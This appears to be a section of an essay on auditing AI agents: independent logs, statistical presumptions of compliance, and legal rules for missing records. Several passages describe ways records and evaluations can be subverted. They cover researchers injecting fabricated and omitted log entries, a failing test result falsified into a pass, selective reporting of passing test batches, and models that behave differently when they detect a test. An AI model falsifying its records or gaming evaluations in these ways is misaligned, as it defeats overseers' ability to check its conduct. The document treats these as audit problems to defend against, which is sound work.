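*Approval tied to the exact action.* In a well-run accounts department, one person approves a payment and another makes it, and the approval names the payee and the amount. An agent often records its own approvals, and a click on "confirm" in its chat window may not identify what the user agreed to. Zhao therefore requires evidence from outside the agent's control that a person approved the details that matter, such as the recipient and the file. Without that evidence, the same-records lemma rules out a verdict of "supported". Asking people to approve each action separately instead of in batches may backfire because they may come to trust the system and click through, and no approval record shows what they understood.

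Audit evidence needs to be complete as well as tamper-evident. In a hash chain, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a later change to an entry breaks the chain. If someone else holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, the firm can't rebuild the chain undetected. But the chain protects only what the writer chose to put in it. In a 2026 test by Dai and colleagues, a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28.

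That was an easy test for the outside log, because the researchers knew what they had planted. In a harder test, they fixed the rules of comparison before making any records and used a model from another vendor. The outside log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The false-alarm rate in an earlier trial is less certain, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the records. Without those exemptions, the comparison would have flagged 37 of 115 clean records. All the runs were coding tasks of seven minutes at most, so they don't show how well the method would work for an agent that runs for days.

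Reading the records more carefully was a poor substitute for having the second log. The language model best at telling altered records from clean ones flagged 49 percent of the altered copies and 5 percent of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote among three, flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the clean ones.

A second log can contain the same false information as the first. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test result into a pass before it reached either the agent's model or the record, so their log of messages to the model also contained the false result. A separate log of the computer's processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it had captured the test program's own exit code.

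The conditions also depend on what "independent" means. Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, which is generous because a harness can easily fabricate an entry. They also assume that the independent writers are accurate, which needs care in practice. In the email case, all three logs belong to the same firm, so a financial auditor would class them as internal evidence. Splitting the logs between departments makes a cover-up harder, as splitting duties does in accounting, but the same management oversees every department. The closest equivalent to a bank statement in that example is the log on the recipient's mail server, which the auditor would need the recipient's help to see.

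### Records that are intact but do not answer the question

A bookkeeper puts each entry in a category, such as travel or wages, and gives it a number that links it to an invoice. Janssen argues that a record of an agent's actions needs similar features to establish a legal finding. It must place each event in the relevant legal category and contain the relation between events on which the finding depends. Janssen calls this test evidentiary adequacy.

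In one of Janssen's examples, an organisation permits agent A to read a deal room that holds confidential information about a transaction, and permits agent B to send messages to a trading desk. A tamper-proof log would list both actions. The organisation has broken the rules only if information from the deal room reached the trading desk, and the log doesn't show whether it did. More entries of the same kind would not help. The record would have to mark the deal room and the desk as opposite sides of a barrier, and trace what B's message drew on. Even then, the record would miss some routes, such as a person reading one screen and typing into another.

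Janssen presents these features as necessary but not sufficient, because a record with all the right labels can still be false. The labels also bring back the problem of who writes the record. A firm that decides which of its own data count as confidential is partly classifying its own conduct, so the auditor has to check the classification as well as the entries.

Brandes considers a different kind of record, one that explains a decision, such as why someone cleared an image for publication. On this account, a record is sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. A record of a wrong decision can still be sufficient, because it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

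Software can check only a little of this. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records, each with a single fault. An existing format check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, even when the fields meant to hold the answers were empty. Brandes's additional checks can catch empty and inconsistent fields, but a well-formed false record passes them all. To find out whether a record is true, a reviewer has to check it against the items it cites or a second record that the decision-maker does not control.

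Real records can satisfy a legal format and still contain very little explanation. Brandes also examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and Brandes used a language model to code the statements, then checked the coding.

Timing matters for decision records much as it does in Rule 803(6). Brandes wants the decision-maker to write the record when issuing the decision, because a reader cannot distinguish an accurate account written later from a rationalisation. If a developer works out its reasons for releasing a model only after an auditor asks, the auditor cannot tell whether they are rationalisations, even if they are honest.

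### How far the contrast holds

Commercial records can be unreliable too. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. The two banks said the documents showing the money were fake. A counterparty's records are of little use unless the auditor gets them directly from the counterparty.

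Ordinary business information also disappears. IAASA warns auditors that a company may discard paper documents after scanning them, and that electronic information may become irretrievable after a time, so auditors may need to ask the company to keep some of it. A duty to keep records also doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners in a study that Brandes cites. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

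Some AI records are ordinary business records. A firm keeps its mail gateway log because it needs to deliver email and trace lost messages, whether or not anyone audits its agent. A company that sells access to a model must count its customers' calls to bill for them, and a customer who is overcharged will object. Such records are credible for the same reasons an invoice is, because the firm keeps them routinely and relies on them, and a counterparty can dispute errors. An auditor has as much reason to accept them as to accept a supplier's books.

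Records held by third parties can also be precise. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched their own outside log exactly. The firm running an agent cannot alter the provider's copies, so they can be used to check the firm even if it rewrites all its own logs. But they cover only what passed between the agent and the model, and would not show whether a person had approved an email.

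This check works best for firms that use someone else's model. A frontier developer that runs its own model internally is both customer and provider, so no outsider holds the matching copy. If it rents its computers, the owner's bills may show roughly how much computing it bought, but not how it used that computing. The developers of the most capable models may therefore have the fewest outside parties that would normally keep records of their internal AI use. An auditor who wants an independent record of that use will usually have to arrange for one before the use takes place.

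## How a default turns missing records into a pass or a fail

When nobody has arranged an independent record in time, the auditor has to rely on whatever records survive. Two auditors can then read the same evidence without error and reach opposite verdicts because they started from different presumptions. Statisticians can state such a presumption exactly, which makes it clear who gains from it.

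### Two ways to set up one test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement the tester keeps unless the evidence against it is strong. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) apply this to AI audits by treating the null hypothesis as the legal presumption, so whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of persuasion.

In their notation, f is the AI system and g(f) measures how far it is over the limit. The system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a limit of 5 percent on failures, g(f) is the failure rate minus 0.05. An auditor who presumes compliance tests

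H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 against H₁: g(f) > 0

and an auditor who presumes non-compliance swaps the two statements:

J₀: g(f) > 0 against J₁: g(f) ≤ 0

Suppose an agent fails 2 of 100 tests and the limit is 5 percent. The auditor will give up a presumption only if results like these would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when the presumption is true. (This second 5 percent is a convention about doubt and has nothing to do with the limit.)

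An auditor who presumes compliance has an easy job. The observed failure rate is 2 percent, nothing suggests a breach, and the system passes. An auditor who presumes non-compliance has to ask how often a system right at the limit would do this well by luck. The chance of two or fewer failures is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.118

or about 12 percent. That is too often to rule luck out, so the system fails.

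Four failures in 200 tests is the same failure rate as 2 in 100, but a system at the limit would have 4 or fewer failures in 200 tests only about 2.6 percent of the time, so the system passes. The default determines who pays for the extra 100 tests. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the developer needs them to pass. If the auditor presumes compliance, the developer can stop at 100 tests or run none, and anyone who suspects the system is non-compliant has to pay for more.

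With 100 tests, the verdict depends on the default for any system with 2 to 9 failures. With 200 tests, it depends on the default for any system with 5 to 15 failures, a narrower range as a share of the tests. The default matters less as evidence accumulates, and when there is no evidence, the verdict depends on it entirely.

The table shows how often each auditor would pass a good system and a bad one after 100 tests.

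| Presumption | Failures allowed in 100 tests | Chance that a system with a 2% failure rate passes | Chance that a system with an 8% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0 to 9 | Over 99.9% | 72% |
| Non-compliance | 0 or 1 | 40% | 0.2% |

A hundred tests is too few under either presumption. Presuming compliance lets most bad systems reach the public, while presuming non-compliance fails the developer of a good system 60 percent of the time. Even with 200 tests, a good system would have only a 63 percent chance of passing under the second presumption.

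The result of an audit depends on how strong the evidence must be as well as on who must provide it. An auditor willing to accept a 20 percent risk of being misled by luck, instead of 5 percent, would pass the agent with 2 failures in 100 under either presumption. Cen and Alur call this allowance the audit's tolerance. They point out that New York City's hiring-audit law calls for statistical significance without naming a null hypothesis. The choice of null hypothesis matters because a significance test can reject it but cannot confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance, "no significant evidence of failure" is also true of a system that nobody tested.

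Presuming non-compliance is also vulnerable to missing records. A system exactly at the limit has about a 3.7 percent chance of passing any one batch of 100 tests. If the developer runs 20 separate batches, the chance that at least one passes is about 53 percent. The developer could submit that batch and not disclose the other 19. Cen and Alur warn in general terms that repeated audits undermine the usual statistical guarantees. To prevent this, the auditor has to fix the number of tests beforehand or see a complete list of the batches, which extends the coverage requirement to the developer's own tests.

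### How radiation surveyors use both presumptions

US agencies use both presumptions for land and buildings that may hold leftover radioactive material. NRC's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which two civilian regulators and the departments of energy and defense published jointly, explains how to show that a site is clean enough to release. Under Scenario A, the surveyor presumes that an area is over the release limit. Under Scenario B, the surveyor presumes that the area meets the limit, meaning that its radiation is indistinguishable from natural background radiation.

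According to the appendices of EPA (2026), a site owner under Scenario A can pay for more measurements or risk cleaning up ground that was already clean. If the surveyor takes too few samples, the likely mistake is an unnecessary clean-up under Scenario A and the release of contaminated ground under Scenario B. The manual therefore advises against less precise measurements under Scenario B, and surveyors can choose the number of measurements so that a contaminated area would probably fail.

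The EPA Science Advisory Board (2025) supported including Scenario B, which presumes compliance, so this default is defensible even for radioactivity. But it is only as reliable as the testing required. In the example of the agent, an auditor who presumes compliance and runs 100 tests passes a system with an 8 percent failure rate almost three times in four. A regulator who presumes compliance should at least set the number of tests, because the developer has little reason to ask for more.

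The comparison is imperfect because a surveyor who has too little evidence can take another soil sample, while an auditor cannot replace a lost approval log from March.

### Choosing the default from the cost of being wrong

If q is the probability that a system does not comply, approving it has an expected cost of q × C_approve, where C_approve is the cost of wrongly approving. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_refuse, where C_refuse is the cost of wrongly refusing. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

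q > C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_approve)

If wrongly approving a system is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the regulator should refuse any system with more than a 5 percent chance of being non-compliant. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. That is the ordinary standard in American civil lawsuits, where the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

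*Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) applies similar reasoning to licences. The evidence needed to refuse a licence should depend on the harm that refusal prevents and the benefits it gives up. An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver. Kaplow also points out that multiplying both the harm and the benefits by the same number does not change the threshold. Someone who wants a strict default in AI audits therefore has to argue that wrongly passing a system is much worse than wrongly failing it, not just that the stakes are high.

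The threshold applies to q, the chance that the system is bad. The 12 percent in the worked example is instead the chance of seeing so few failures if the system is right at the limit. To get q, the auditor also needs to know how common bad systems are. Suppose half of all submitted systems have a failure rate of 2 percent and the other half, the bad ones, have a rate of 8 percent. A system with 2 failures in 100 tests then has about a 3 percent chance of being bad. A regulator with a 5 percent threshold should approve it, even though it failed the hypothesis test that presumed non-compliance. If four in five submitted systems are bad, the chance rises to 12 percent and the regulator should refuse.

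Kaplow thinks it would be a mistake to ignore such base rates when regulating future conduct, just as it would be for a doctor reading a test result. But nobody has a reliable base rate for frontier models, because there are few of them and people disagree about which ones were dangerous. The formula is still useful because it separates disagreement about how likely a model is to be unsafe from disagreement about how bad each mistake would be, and the two are often confused.

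It also applies to gaps. If the record contains no relevant evidence, q stays roughly where it was before the audit, except for any change due to the gap itself. A developer's refusal to hand over a document raises q more than a failed disk does. A regulator with a 5 percent threshold should refuse an undocumented system if half of all such systems are bad, and approve it if only 1 in 100 is. A fixed rule such as "gaps always count against the developer" can't be right in all these cases, although a regulator may still prefer a simple rule because it is harder to argue with.

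### Counting the records that are missing

Suppose an independent count shows that an agent took 1,000 actions in March. Records survive for 900 of them, and 9 show a violation. If the auditor ignores the missing actions, the violation rate is 9 in 900, or 1.0 percent. But the worst-case bounds on the true rate are 0.9 percent (9 in 1,000), if every missing action complied, and 10.9 percent (109 in 1,000), if none did.

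In general, with N actions, R surviving records and V violations found in them, the violation rate lies between V/N and (V + N − R)/N. These bounds differ by the share of records that are missing, here 10 percentage points, and reading the other 900 more carefully does not narrow the gap.

Reporting 0.9 percent assumes that every missing action was compliant, while reporting 10.9 percent assumes that every one was non-compliant. Dropping the missing actions is not neutral either, because it assumes they were like the recorded ones.

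The auditor can test that assumption against the 5 percent limit. For the March rate to exceed it, at least 42 of the 100 missing actions would have to be violations, which is 42 times the rate among the recorded ones. That many would be unlikely if a disk failed at random, but unsurprising if someone with access to the logs chose which ones to delete. If the auditor reports the figure of 42 as well as the range of 0.9 to 10.9 percent, readers can better judge whether the March rate exceeded the limit.

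All of this depends on knowing that there were 1,000 actions. If the only count comes from the agent's own log, there may be other actions that nobody knows about, and the upper bound is meaningless.

### Why financial auditors count a lost document as a failure

Financial auditors have a fixed rule for missing items, at least when they test a sample. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British and Irish text of the international standard on sampling, covers items that an auditor selects but cannot test, for example because the paperwork is lost. The auditor first looks for another way to check the item. If there is none, the auditor must treat the item as a deviation (a case where staff did not follow the procedure) or, in a test of amounts, as a misstatement. The AUASB's Australian standard has the same paragraph. The revisions that the IAASB proposed in August 2026 are to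 three other standards.

Suppose an auditor picks 60 of the firm's March emails at random. Of these, 58 have a valid approval and 2 date from a period for which the approval log is lost. If the auditor counts those 2 as deviations, the 95 percent upper bound on the deviation rate for the month is about 10.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with two or fewer deviations would occur less than 5 percent of the time. If the auditor drops the two emails, the result is 0 deviations in 58 and the bound is about 5.0 percent, about half as high.

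Under the American counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5 percent may accept a sample of 60 with no deviations, but two or more may be too many. The two lost approvals could therefore change the firm's result from a pass to a fail, even though no one had found an unapproved email.

The auditor may not avoid this by choosing two other emails. The FRC text allows replacements only for items to which the test does not apply. If the sample includes a properly voided cheque, for example, there was no payment to authorise, so the auditor picks another cheque. Allowing replacements for lost records would let a company improve its results by losing its worst ones.

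The PCAOB version is a little softer. Auditors should "ordinarily" count items they cannot test as deviations, and should consider why they could not test them. When testing amounts, they can first ask whether the conclusion would change if every missing item were wrong. If not, they can leave those items alone, and if so, they should look for other evidence. They should also ask whether the reason for the gap casts doubt on management's integrity. It is sensible to use worst-case bounds this way, to find which gaps deserve more work.

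These standards are consistent with the undecidable verdict on the email tx-31, because they concern whether the auditor can rely on the company's approval procedure, not whether a particular payment was approved. PCAOB accepts that a payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. The auditor counts it as a deviation because an approval that nobody can show is no basis for relying on the procedure. An AI auditor could likewise conclude about March that nobody knows whether a person approved tx-31, and that the firm's approval system is not reliable enough to show that its emails were approved.

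The rule is tolerable in accounting because wrongly distrusting a procedure that works usually just means more work. According to the FRC text, auditors worry mainly about trusting a procedure that does not work, since that can lead to a wrong opinion. In the email example, the auditor could extend the sample. If no more deviations turned up, the auditor would need 124 emails in all to bring the upper bound below 5 percent, so the two lost records would add 64 checks.

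That consequence is mild. It would be much more serious in an AI audit where a deviation led straight to a public "fail" or a fine, and the cost formula would then yield a less severe rule. Anyone who adopts ISA 530's treatment of lost items should also adopt the second round of checks.

### Declining to give an opinion

When a financial auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, missing evidence does not count as proof of an error. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), what the auditor should do depends on whether they have found a significant error or cannot tell if there is one, and on how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

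| What the auditor knows | The problem is confined to part of the accounts | The problem could run through the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| There is a significant error | Qualified opinion, "except for the effects of" the error | Adverse opinion |
| There is too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion, "except for the possible effects of" the gap | Disclaimer of opinion |

An adverse opinion means that the accounts are wrong, and the auditor needs sufficient evidence to give one. A disclaimer means that the auditor gives no opinion. Missing evidence alone can never produce an adverse opinion, no matter how much is missing.

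The scheme carries over quite well to the March emails. If the firm lost one hour of its log and everything else checked out, the auditor could report that every email complied with P-7, except for the possible effects of the missing hour. If the firm lost the log for the whole month, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. The three verdicts of supported, contradicted and undecidable don't distinguish a small gap from one too large to allow a conclusion, so one lost hour and a lost month can both leave the claim about March undecidable.

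IAASA treats a gap that management created differently from an accidental one, though mostly in the steps before the opinion. Destroyed accounting records are an example of a gap caused by circumstances beyond the company's control. If management instead restricts the auditor's work, for example by preventing the auditor from watching a stock count, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally reports this to the people who oversee management and looks for other evidence. If there is none and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign where the law allows, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A restriction may also make the auditor more suspicious of fraud.

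Some of the drafting rules would be useful in AI audits too. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, at least under the same accounting rules. The report must also normally leave out the section on key audit matters, because it could make the accounts look more credible than they are. In a qualified opinion, the auditor may not use the words "subject to", because readers might not notice how much they weaken the opinion. Without similar rules, an AI developer could quote a clean result on toxic language from a report whose auditor could not reach any conclusion about dangerous capabilities.

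Like any open verdict, a disclaimer leaves the decision to the regulator and the customer, and each will need a default of their own.

### Should companies have to prove that their systems are safe?

The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* objects to a habit among people who test language models for dangerous abilities. If the testers find nothing, everyone assumes that the model is safe. The essay argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe and that a government body, or one that the government approves, should review the evidence. It gives three main reasons:

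- Releasing a dangerous model could destroy or disempower humanity, while holding back a safe one costs a few years or decades of benefits.
- Testers may be unable to detect some dangers, particularly if a model has an incentive to hide them.
- Developers have more money, expertise and access than any independent auditor.

Drug companies in the United States already work under such a rule. They must do the research and get the regulator's approval before they sell a new medicine.

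Others have reached similar conclusions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in New Zealand's *Nuclear Tests* case. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof where damage may be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information about it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have governments decide how much risk is acceptable and developers show that they are within that limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require companies to notify the government of large training runs. Later, regulators might require a risk assessment beforehand and perhaps approve each run, as they do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

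These reasons support different burdens. The developer has the information, which is a good reason to give it the burden of production, since it can hand over its logs and test results more easily than anyone else can reconstruct them. This is a weaker reason to decide every point still open after that against the developer, because it may have all the records and still not know whether its model is dangerous. The case for putting the burden of persuasion on developers rests mainly on the unequal consequences of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a model, so it is only as strong as the estimate of those consequences.

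Tests can support a claim that a model's failure rate is below a stated number, although no finite set of tests could establish that "the model is not dangerous". If 59 well-chosen tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. Setting a threshold, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes, therefore answers part of the common objection that nobody can prove a negative.

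To show by testing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test would invalidate them all. So for the rare disasters that worry people most, test results alone cannot meet the burden of proof. A developer would need another kind of argument, such as that its safeguards would contain the model even if it misbehaved. *Shifting the burden of proof* acknowledges that nobody yet has a concrete account of what evidence would be enough. Until someone does, a legal duty to prove safety is in effect a ban.

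The argument that wrongly approving a model does far more harm than wrongly refusing one has the same difficulty. If wrong approval is a million times worse, the regulator should refuse whenever the chance of disaster is above roughly one in a million. It is hard to imagine evidence about a new and very capable model that would bring the estimate that low, so the rule amounts to a ban. Any supporters who accept this should defend the ban on its merits and say which models it covers, because the ratio of harms is far lower for an agent that sends emails.

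A second reply is that no one will pass if auditors count every missing record as a violation. If the limit on violations is 5 percent, a firm that has lost more than 5 percent of its records fails under this worst-case counting even if every surviving record is perfect. Incomplete records are common enough for this to matter, as the SWE-agent runs showed. Regulators could not use a test that everyone fails to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. They would probably start granting exceptions, which would then determine how missing records were treated in practice.

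This is a good objection to worst-case counting as an automatic rule. It is a much weaker objection to what financial auditors do, because they look for other evidence first, use the worst case to see whether a gap matters, and can extend the sample afterwards. It is also weaker where the firm knew in advance which records it had to keep.

The most important reply for rule design is that a presumption of fault suits licensing better than punishment. A licence concerns what someone may do next. If the regulator wrongly refuses one, the main loss is the benefit of the activity, often only until the applicant returns with better evidence. Kaplow argues that with penalties, the standard of proof also changes how people behave beforehand. A low standard deters harmful conduct, but it may also deter harmless conduct that could be mistaken for it. A government that needs little proof can also use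 the courts against its opponents, which Kaplow regards as one possible justification for the high standard in criminal trials.

Many real decisions both prevent future harm and impose a penalty. Revoking a licence keeps a dangerous driver off the road and also punishes the driver, and Kaplow would weigh the two sets of effects together in such cases. Similarly, ordering a developer to withdraw a model that people already use prevents future harm but also imposes a loss that other developers will try to avoid.

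For the firm with the email agent, the same gap in its records can justify one response and not another. A client could reasonably refuse to let the agent handle its documents in April because the firm cannot show who approved the emails in March. A regulator who wants to fine the firm for sending an unapproved email needs evidence that it sent one, unless a statute lets the regulator presume so when the approval record is missing.

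## Legal rules that count gaps and ambiguity against the party that made the record

Several statutes and court rules let a decision-maker presume facts against the party responsible for a missing record, and an old rule of contract law similarly interprets unclear words against the party that wrote them. The rules differ in what triggers them, what the decision-maker then presumes, how that party can rebut the presumption, and whether they require fault. Most of them would not apply to the firm that lost its March approval log.

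### Unclear words

Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. Suppose an insurance policy covers "sudden" pollution, which could mean either abrupt or merely unexpected. Because the insurer chose the word, a court applying the rule would adopt the meaning that covers the policyholder's claim.

Leib and Thel's *Contra Proferentem and the Role of the Jury in Contract Interpretation* reviews the justifications for interpreting ambiguous contract terms against the drafter. The most common is that drafters will write more clearly if ambiguity is held against them. Another is that the rule protects the public from companies that write obscure forms to trap customers. Some recent scholars doubt both. They argue that a company using one form with thousands of customers mainly wants each clause to have a single predictable meaning,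 even an unfavorable one, which it can plan around.

How much the rule matters depends on when a court applies it. Some courts, mainly in insurance cases, apply it before asking what the parties intended. Most American courts use it as a last resort, when other evidence of what the parties meant hasn't settled the question. Under California's guidance, judges mention it only to a deadlocked jury. Juries in Mississippi, Virginia and New York can weigh it alongside the other evidence. The last-resort version would suit an AI auditor best, because the developer is usually available to explain what it meant.

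The rule is weakest when both sides negotiated and drafted the text together. A large company with good lawyers can still rely on it. One federal appeals court thought it irrelevant that Morgan Stanley was a sophisticated customer, because the bank had not negotiated the terms of its insurance policy.

A drafter can also try to escape the rule by adding a clause that bars interpreting the contract against its drafter. Leib and Thel found only one case that discussed such a clause, a 2011 Kentucky dispute over a divorce settlement. The court would not let the clause protect deliberate ambiguities but was willing to enforce it for accidental ones. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, said in a 2013 draft on liability insurance that the parties could not waive the rule at all.

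Part of the rationale for reading ambiguity against the drafter also applies to system cards and safety cases. They aren't bargains, since the public can't negotiate their wording and a reviewer wants to learn about a model rather than enforce a deal. But the developer chose the words, usually knows what it meant by them, and can fix a vague sentence far more easily than thousands of readers can guess its meaning. In this respect a system card resembles an insurer's standard form, and courts apply the rule most readily to such forms.

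How to read a document "against" its author depends on what the reader is using it for. Suppose a system card says that a model "underwent extensive testing for cyber risks". If a reviewer uses that sentence as evidence of safety, the unfavorable reading is the one that supports safety least, perhaps a few days of tests on an early version. If an auditor is checking a promise, such as "a person approves every external email", the unfavorable reading is the most demanding one, so a blanket approval given in advance would not count. Neither reading implies that the model is dangerous or that anyone sent an unapproved email. The rule determines only what the developer has claimed, not whether the claim is true, so it is much milder and easier to defend than a presumption about a missing record.

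The exceptions would also carry over. If a developer and an outside reviewer work through several drafts of a safety case together, any ambiguity that remains is partly the reviewer's responsibility. A developer might also state in the document that nothing in it is a commitment. Any audit standard that adopted the rule would need to specify whether that statement has any effect. The American Law Institute's answer seems right for documents that readers cannot negotiate.

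No AI audit standard or published proposal appears to count ambiguity against the party that made the record, even though developers leave important terms undefined in real safety cases. In the closest proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access without justification, but this doesn't cover a company that grants access and provides vague records.

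### Destroyed and lost evidence

In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop for valuation. An apprentice there removed the stones and handed back the empty setting. The goldsmith did not produce the jewel at trial, so nobody could say what it was worth. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced it, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the value of the finest jewel that would fit the socket.

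This presumption affected only how much the boy would receive. He still had to prove that the shop had taken his jewel. The goldsmith could have ended the presumption at any time by producing the jewel, if he still had it. The case would have been much harder if the goldsmith had been honest and his shop had burned down.

American lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence *spoliation*. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness was enough to justify an adverse inference, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) settled the question for electronic records but did not change the law on physical evidence.

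A court applying the rule has to work through several steps, set out in the text and drafters' notes that e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces:

1. The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable.
2. The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps.
3. Nobody can restore it or find a substitute.
4. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm.
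5. Only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavorable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

The drafters required intent partly because a party that destroys a record to keep it out of court probably feared its contents, while a careless party may have lost a record that would have helped it. Presuming that the lost record was unfavorable could then turn the trial against the careless party when the record itself would not have.

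Suppose a careless firm loses 2 percent of its logs, whatever they contain. A missing log is then no evidence of what it contained. Suppose another firm loses 2 percent of its harmless logs by accident but destroys half of its damaging ones. Its damaging logs are 25 times as likely to be missing as its harmless ones, so when a log is missing, the odds that it was damaging rise 25-fold. It is difficult to tell which kind of firm one is dealing with, and courts rely on circumstantial evidence to do so. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of how judges first applied the rule, describes a case in which a court found intent because a man with long experience in information technology had deleted a great deal of data and had no credible explanation. Another court found no bad faith where a company had destroyed documents under its routine retention policy.

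If nobody expected a lawsuit when the firm in the email case moved its files, Rule 37(e) would not apply to the lost March log. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the rule relies on the duty to preserve that courts had already developed and does not create a new one. A retention duty under another law does not settle the matter. The drafters warn that such duties often serve purposes unrelated to the lawsuit, and that breaching one doesn't prove that a party's efforts to preserve evidence for the lawsuit were unreasonable.

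If the firm had already received a complaint about its emails, a careless loss would still not justify presuming that the approvals were missing, but the court could order a milder remedy. *Amended Rule 37(e)* gives examples that would be useful to auditors. One court barred a party from offering testimony about what people had seen on a missing stretch of video. Another planned to tell jurors that the party who had asked for a video was not at fault for its loss, and that they should not think less of his account because no recording supported it.

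An auditor could treat the March emails the same way. If the firm has lost its log, the auditor can decline to accept a manager's recollection of having approved everything. The firm then can't replace a record that might have hurt it with testimony that is sure to favor it. The auditor still hasn't presumed a violation, so the verdict on each email stays open.

### Records that the law requires

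The rules are stricter on producers who had a legal duty to keep the record. Employers in the United States, for example, have to record their employees' hours. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.*, a 1946 U.S. Supreme Court case, workers at a pottery claimed pay for time their employer had not counted. They had no exact figures because keeping them was the employer's job.

Under the Court's rule, a worker first has to prove that he did work for which he was not properly paid, and offer enough evidence for a "just and reasonable inference" about how much work he did. The employer then has to produce evidence of the precise amount of work or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it can do neither, the court may award approximate damages, and an employer that failed to keep the required records cannot object that the award is imprecise.

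Suppose a worker testifies that she spent about 20 minutes a day setting up before her paid shift, 250 days a year, or roughly 83 hours a year. An employer with no time records can't defeat her claim by pointing out that the true figure may be 70. But it could reduce the award by showing, for example, that the building opened only ten minutes before the shift.

Congress later changed what counts as paid work, but the rule about records still applies. A federal appeals court applied it in *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2021), 75 years after it was established. Workers can also use statistical evidence under the rule. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), employees at a meat plant had no records of the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, so an expert timed 744 videotaped instances and averaged them. The Supreme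 Court let the employees rely on those averages.

This rule would help when an auditor can prove that violations occurred but not how many. If an auditor showed that an agent sent some emails without approval in March, and the firm had broken a duty to log approvals, the auditor could estimate the number from a sample of April's emails or by rerunning the agent on similar tasks. The firm would then have the burden of showing that the estimate was too high. The rule would not help much with tx-31, the email from the lost hour, because the question there is whether a violation occurred at all.

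An American hiring rule lets officials infer the violation itself from missing records if a second condition is also met. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, call for employers to keep data on how their hiring methods, including tests, affect different groups. The agencies generally see evidence of "adverse impact" when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a screening program passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, which the agencies would generally treat as evidence of adverse impact.

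An employer might avoid that problem by not keeping the figures. The text published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2024), therefore allows the agencies to infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the data, but only if the employer also has fewer members of the group in that job than one would expect from the relevant labor market. Even then, the agencies don't have to draw the inference.

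The second condition makes this one of the better models for AI audits, because the gap strengthens evidence that already supports the same conclusion. In the email case, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant, which on its own is weak evidence of a violation. A rule modeled on the guidelines would let a regulator combine that evidence with the firm's failure to keep a required log and infer that nobody had approved the email. It would not permit that inference about an email whose entry named a grant.

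The guidelines may not last much longer. The Justice Department concluded in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that they are unlawful, and the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations (OPM, 2026). According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC sent a final rule withdrawing the "interpretive" parts of its version to the White House for review on 16 October. The agency expected the change to take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, covers the record-keeping parts. It is unclear whether the inference from missing data will survive, because it concerns both records and their interpretation, and the rule's text is not public.

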